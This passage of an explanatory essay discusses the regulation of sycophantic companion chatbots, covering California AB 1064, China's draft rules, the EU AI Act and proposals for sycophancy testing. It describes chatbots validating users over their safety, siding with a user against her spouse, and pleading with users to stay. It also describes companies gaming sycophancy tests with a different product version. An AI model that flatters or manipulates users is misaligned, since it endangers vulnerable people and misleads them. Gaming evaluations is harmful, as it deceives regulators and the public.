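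Another California bill, Assembly Bill 1064, came closer. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably put validating the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety, but it would not have protected adults like Ruth. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that its restrictions were so broad that they might keep minors from using such products at all.

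China's internet regulator went further on dependence in its draft measures for human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. The draft would bar providers from designing products to replace social interaction or make users dependent. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when someone shows extreme emotions or addiction, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. The rule on leaving addresses the pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The draft would also prohibit emotional manipulation and misleading users into unreasonable decisions. That might cover agreeing with a dangerous plan, but probably not ordinary flattery.

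Measuring dependence could discourage people who fear exposure from confiding in a chatbot. To decide whether Ruth is becoming dependent, a provider has to analyse what she writes at one in the morning, and perhaps record its conclusion. A rule meant to protect her could then give her a reason to hide her drinking from the chatbot as well. Neither of the American state laws gives her confidences the protection they would have with a therapist.

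The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator would struggle to apply this to a chatbot that sides with Ruth against her husband, because it would have to show that the agreement was manipulative and that it caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

A direct ban on sycophancy would need a definition that holds up in court, and researchers still disagree about how much agreement is normal between people. Lawmakers could more easily require companies to test for sycophancy, using conversations that independent researchers choose, and publish the results. Companies would have to test the app as the public gets it, with its memory and added instructions switched on. Otherwise a company could publish the score for the version it sells to programmers, even if the public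 app is more agreeable.
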